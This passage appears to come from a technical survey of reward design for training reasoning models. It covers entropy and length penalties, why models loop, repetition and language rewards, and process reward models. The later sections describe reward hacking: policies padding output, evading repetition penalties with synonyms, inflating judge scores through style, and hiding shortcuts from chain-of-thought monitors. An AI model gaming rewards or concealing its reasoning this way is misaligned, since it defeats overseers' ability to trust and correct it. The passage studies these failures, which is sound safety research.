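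Their objection may not apply to every penalty. The grade-school answers in Ling and colleagues' experiment shrank by 87% on average. Trimming a few very long responses could produce that reduction only if those responses contained at least 87% of all the tokens.

SHAPE answers the objection by penalizing segments with a discount that depends on their length. Another answer is to penalize steps that add no information. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fall in the model's entropy from one step to the next could identify good steps, but this measure distinguished correct steps from first errors no better than chance. Across whole solutions, entropy did fall further in correct ones than in incorrect ones.

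They therefore also settled on one score per response. If $H_t$ is the average entropy of step $t$ and the response has $T$ steps, a correct response earns

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{T \log 20} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(H_t, \dots, H_T)\right) \cdot \exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\frac{\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right),$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths. The maximum makes late uncertainty expensive. Entropies of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 give a first factor of 0.82, while the same values in the order 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 give 0.77.

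This formula could reward padding. Adding four filler steps with an entropy of 0.05 to the first response would raise its first factor from 0.82 to 0.90. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the length factor would cancel that gain only if the filler made the response 1.8 standard deviations longer. Repeated text makes especially good filler because a model becomes more confident as it repeats itself.

### Why reasoning models loop

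Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave AIME problems to several open models and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Loops were common at low temperature, where a model chooses its most probable tokens more consistently. A 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose solutions it had learned from. This second small model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

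Pipis and colleagues attribute this to imperfect learning and demonstrate two mechanisms in small models trained on an artificial path-finding task. The first arises when the next useful step is hard to learn but a repetitive one is easy. Suppose the training examples make progress 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell which of five possible next steps is right, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each a probability of 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, becomes the most probable choice, and at low temperature the model chooses it repeatedly.

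The second mechanism is correlated error. A model that slightly favors one option at a decision point tends to favor it again at similar points. In one response, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake several times.

Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the small models still gave longer responses than the model they had learned from. Pipis and colleagues therefore call a higher temperature a stopgap. Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy, which could encourage loops in the same way as a lower temperature, though Pipis and colleagues did not test this.

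### Penalizing repetition

A repetition penalty applied during sampling lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so repetitive loops can return when the user turns the penalty off. It can also interfere with mathematics, where a solution has to reuse the same numbers and symbols. Training rollouts generated with the penalty no longer come from the policy that the update assumes.

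A penalty in the reward changes the policy itself. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) needed one in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* because of how they rewarded length. Their reward favored short correct answers over long ones, but penalized wrong answers less when they were longer, to encourage the model to keep trying. With enough training, the policy lengthened its responses to hard problems by repeating itself.

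One response to repetition has been to penalize the tokens in repeated sequences, with a separate discount factor that keeps the penalty close to the repetition. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a token 100 places before the repeated text gets 37% of the penalty, and one 1,000 places before it gets almost none. A penalty on the whole response would also discourage the sound reasoning that came before the repetition.

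Exact matching is easy to evade. A rule that checks for 30 identical tokens misses a loop that changes one word in every 29. In PURE, the policy switched to near-synonyms. Some loops repeat an idea without repeating its wording. One model that Pipis and colleagues tested kept deriving the same fact before it began to repeat a sentence. Detecting these loops requires judging meaning, which brings back the errors of a learned reward model.

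### Keeping to one language

An outcome reward is indifferent to the language of the reasoning, and DeepSeek found that R1-Zero often mixed languages. In training R1, it added a reward for consistency:

$$R_{\text{lang}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

The earlier example "17 × 20 = 340, 然后加上 68, so the total is 408" has four English words and two Chinese ones, so it scores 0.67 for language. If a correct answer earns 1, the total is 1.67. The same solution in English would get 2 and a wrong answer in English would get 1, so correctness still matters more than language in this case.

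Normalization can also upset this balance. If a group has four correct answers, three entirely in English and one with a consistency score of 0.95, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73. Without the language reward, the only wrong answer in a group of four would get the same advantage.

DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Consistency remained stable during training with the reward but deteriorated without it. The reward left accuracy similar in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people found the reasoning easier to read.

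## Side effects of judging the written reasoning

Length limits and language rewards depend on the form of a response, while process reward models (PRMs) and judge models score its content. A trainer who rewards these scores assumes that higher-scoring text reflects better reasoning. This assumption fails if the policy learns to write text that only looks sound, or to leave out whatever would lower its score while still behaving the same way.

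### What a final-answer reward lets through

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to judge the written reasoning: a check of the final answer gives the same score to a sound deduction and to a guess with made-up reasoning. Suppose a policy derives the answer to a hard problem in 5% of attempts, but guessing succeeds in 10% because the answer is a single digit. Training on final answers then favors guessing. If one of 16 rollouts is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, whether the policy derived the answer or guessed it.

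*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) measured how often released models take such shortcuts on science and mathematics problems. It counts a solution as a shortcut if it replaces the derivation that the problem tests with a search, a guess or a remembered result. For example, when asked for the longest closed route through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, one model stated a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and gave no argument that it holds in general.

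A panel of language models, calibrated on solutions that experts had labeled, flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Across eleven models, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers to the harder problems came from shortcuts. These figures are approximate because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts in the expert-labeled solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the valid ones.

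Some of the flagged shortcuts are sound. One problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer is correct, and a reward that penalized this method would penalize valid reasoning.

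All these measurements describe finished models, so what Ren and colleagues say about training is conjecture. They compared successive versions of three model families and found that the shortcut rate generally fell, although it rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. They suggest that current training curbs some shortcuts without eliminating them. Successive versions differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of final-answer rewards. The early experiment by Uesato and colleagues tested this effect more directly. It found more reasoning mistakes behind correct answers when models were trained on final answers than when they were trained with step labels.

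Models that are kept from using shortcuts do not necessarily derive the answer instead. Ren and colleagues told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Of the 8.2 percentage points lost, 4.8 came from shortcut answers and 3.4 from valid ones.

### Judging whether text looks like a derivation

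Checking individual steps is a poor way to find shortcuts, because a shortcut such as a numerical search may not contain any wrong steps. Ren and colleagues tried a step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It flagged about 85% of the shortcuts but also 53% of the valid solutions, which contained small slips. Penalizing every flagged solution in training would therefore penalize more than half of the valid ones.

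Judges that look for shortcuts directly can be misled by how a solution looks. Ren and colleagues examined disagreements between an early version of their judge and the experts. They found that the judge assessed whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had carried out the essential steps. One solution included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867. If this judge's verdicts determined the reward in training, a model would get the same reward for claiming to have done the check as for doing it, and would use fewer tokens.

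Tiwari and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs for the same weakness. The table shows the average change in their scores, which range from 0 to 1, after different edits.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Changing the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
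| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of wording had little effect on either PRM's scores, which is the desired behavior. Both PRMs gave lower scores when the numbers in the solution no longer matched the question, although Skywork's score fell much less. Qwen heavily penalized most unfounded assumptions but accepted many others. Its score hardly changed when the question was removed, which suggests that it relies largely on whether the text is internally consistent.

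Tiwari and colleagues write that, for an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's mostly stayed high. This conflicts with the averages they report, which are −0.20 for Skywork and −0.32 for Qwen.

They conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. This is too strong for Qwen, given its response to changed numbers. Skywork estimates the chance of success, which could explain its small response to unfounded assumptions even if it doesn't just detect fluency. In one of their examples, the inserted text assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues the calculation. If the calculation never uses that assumption, the solution can still reach the right answer.

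### Scores that rise while accuracy does not

A PRM that ignores style in ordinary solutions may still reward style once a policy has trained on its scores. When Tiwari and colleagues used a PRM as the only reward, accuracy stayed near zero while its average score rose to over 0.8 with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and to 1.0 with the Qwen PRM.

They then rephrased the solutions from the Skywork run without changing the mathematics. On problems that the policy had not trained on, the average scores were as follows:

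| Solutions | Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so that part came from style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy stayed near zero in training, so it is not evidence of better reasoning. The policy may have learned to make the kinds of claims that the PRM scores too highly.

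Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02. The PRM's size may explain some of the difference. When Tiwari and colleagues added 100 tokens chosen to raise the score, the smaller Skywork PRM's average for flawed solutions to new problems rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The added tokens were typically formatting and connectives such as "Therefore". The same kind of attack raised the larger Skywork PRM's average only from 0.320 to 0.377 and lowered Qwen's from 0.287 to 0.245. Each average covers just eight solutions.

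The policy could rarely solve the training problems, so accuracy had little chance to improve. The runs show that scores can rise without accuracy improving, but this doesn't always happen. The policies trained with PURE, for example, became more accurate before they learned to exploit their PRM.

### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

Google has estimated the effects of putting direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. It analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

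Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that wording associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall measures wording, so it does not mean that 61% of the hacks became silent. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone reading the reasoning could still have found almost two thirds of the hacks, but about four times as many would have escaped notice as at the start.

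In a comparable run without this direct pressure on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure caused the drop in wording, but it does not show that the pressure caused the rise in hacking. The rest of the reward might have encouraged hacking anyway.

A penalty for shortcuts that a judge detects in the reasoning could produce this pattern, because the policy can usually avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut. Suppose an honest attempt passes a test 50% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. A pass earns 1, and the judge subtracts 0.6 when it detects a shortcut. It detects 95% of the shortcuts that the policy discusses and 10% of the others.

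| Behavior | Average reward without penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Openly discussed shortcut | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Silent shortcut | 0.90 | 0.84 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more reward than an open shortcut, as intended, but a silent shortcut earns more than either. If the policy almost never takes shortcuts silently, training initially moves it toward honest attempts. In Google's run, however, about one in nine shortcuts was silent from the start, so training already had examples of silent shortcuts to reinforce.

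This could also explain an earlier result from OpenAI. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a judge of the reasoning to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved under light optimization. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) recounts that models learned to hide their intent under strong optimization.

### Which rewards are exposed

A reward creates this incentive if the policy can increase it by changing what it writes about its behavior without changing the behavior.

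| Reward or penalty | What it depends on | Can rewording or omission alone increase the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| PRM or judge's score for steps | Meaning of the text | Yes |
| Overlap with a reference solution | Words of the text | Yes |
| Repetition penalty | Repeated strings | Yes, by rewording |
| Measured chance of success | Answers that follow the text | Only if the answers change |
| Length or truncation penalty | Number of tokens | Only by shortening the text |
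| Answer check | Final answer | No |

The problem also arises without learned judges, as when PURE's policy evaded repetition penalties by using near-synonyms. Gating a PRM by the final answer makes its score matter in fewer rollouts, but in those rollouts the policy can still gain by changing its wording.

Rewarding a policy for the measured chance of success does not encourage it to hide shortcuts or discourage it from taking them. A guess that leads to the right answer raises the measured chance of success whether or not the written reasoning discloses the guess. Answer checks also reward a correct guess regardless of disclosure. A length penalty does not target disclosures specifically, but it discourages every unnecessary sentence, and a sentence disclosing a shortcut is often unnecessary.

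Even a reward based only on the output can affect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its reasoning look safe too. The model may generalize from producing safe-looking outputs to producing safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case the update reinforces both. This result concerns rewards based on whether an output looks acceptable, so it may not apply when a program compares a number with the known answer.

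*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that developers could also create the pressure themselves, over several training runs, if they read the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. They would fix the flaws that models mention and leave those that models exploit without mentioning, so later runs would reward only unmentioned exploits.

A trainer could instead reward reasoning for being informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that optimization pressure need not make models hide their behavior, and proposes rewarding the mutual information $I(O; Z \mid X)$. This measures how much the reasoning $Z$ reveals about the output $O$ once the prompt $X$ is known. If $Y$ is the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether the output uses a shortcut, the total splits into two parts:

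$$I(O; Z \mid X) = I(Y; Z \mid X) + I(O; Z \mid X, Y).$$

Only $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ helps the monitor. The paper acknowledges that this part may not rise when the total does, and its argument assumes that training never removes information about the output. A penalty on mentioning shortcuts would undermine that assumption. If a trainer used both rewards, the total could grow, for example, from 5 bits to 6 while the information about shortcuts fell from 0.9 bits to 0.5.
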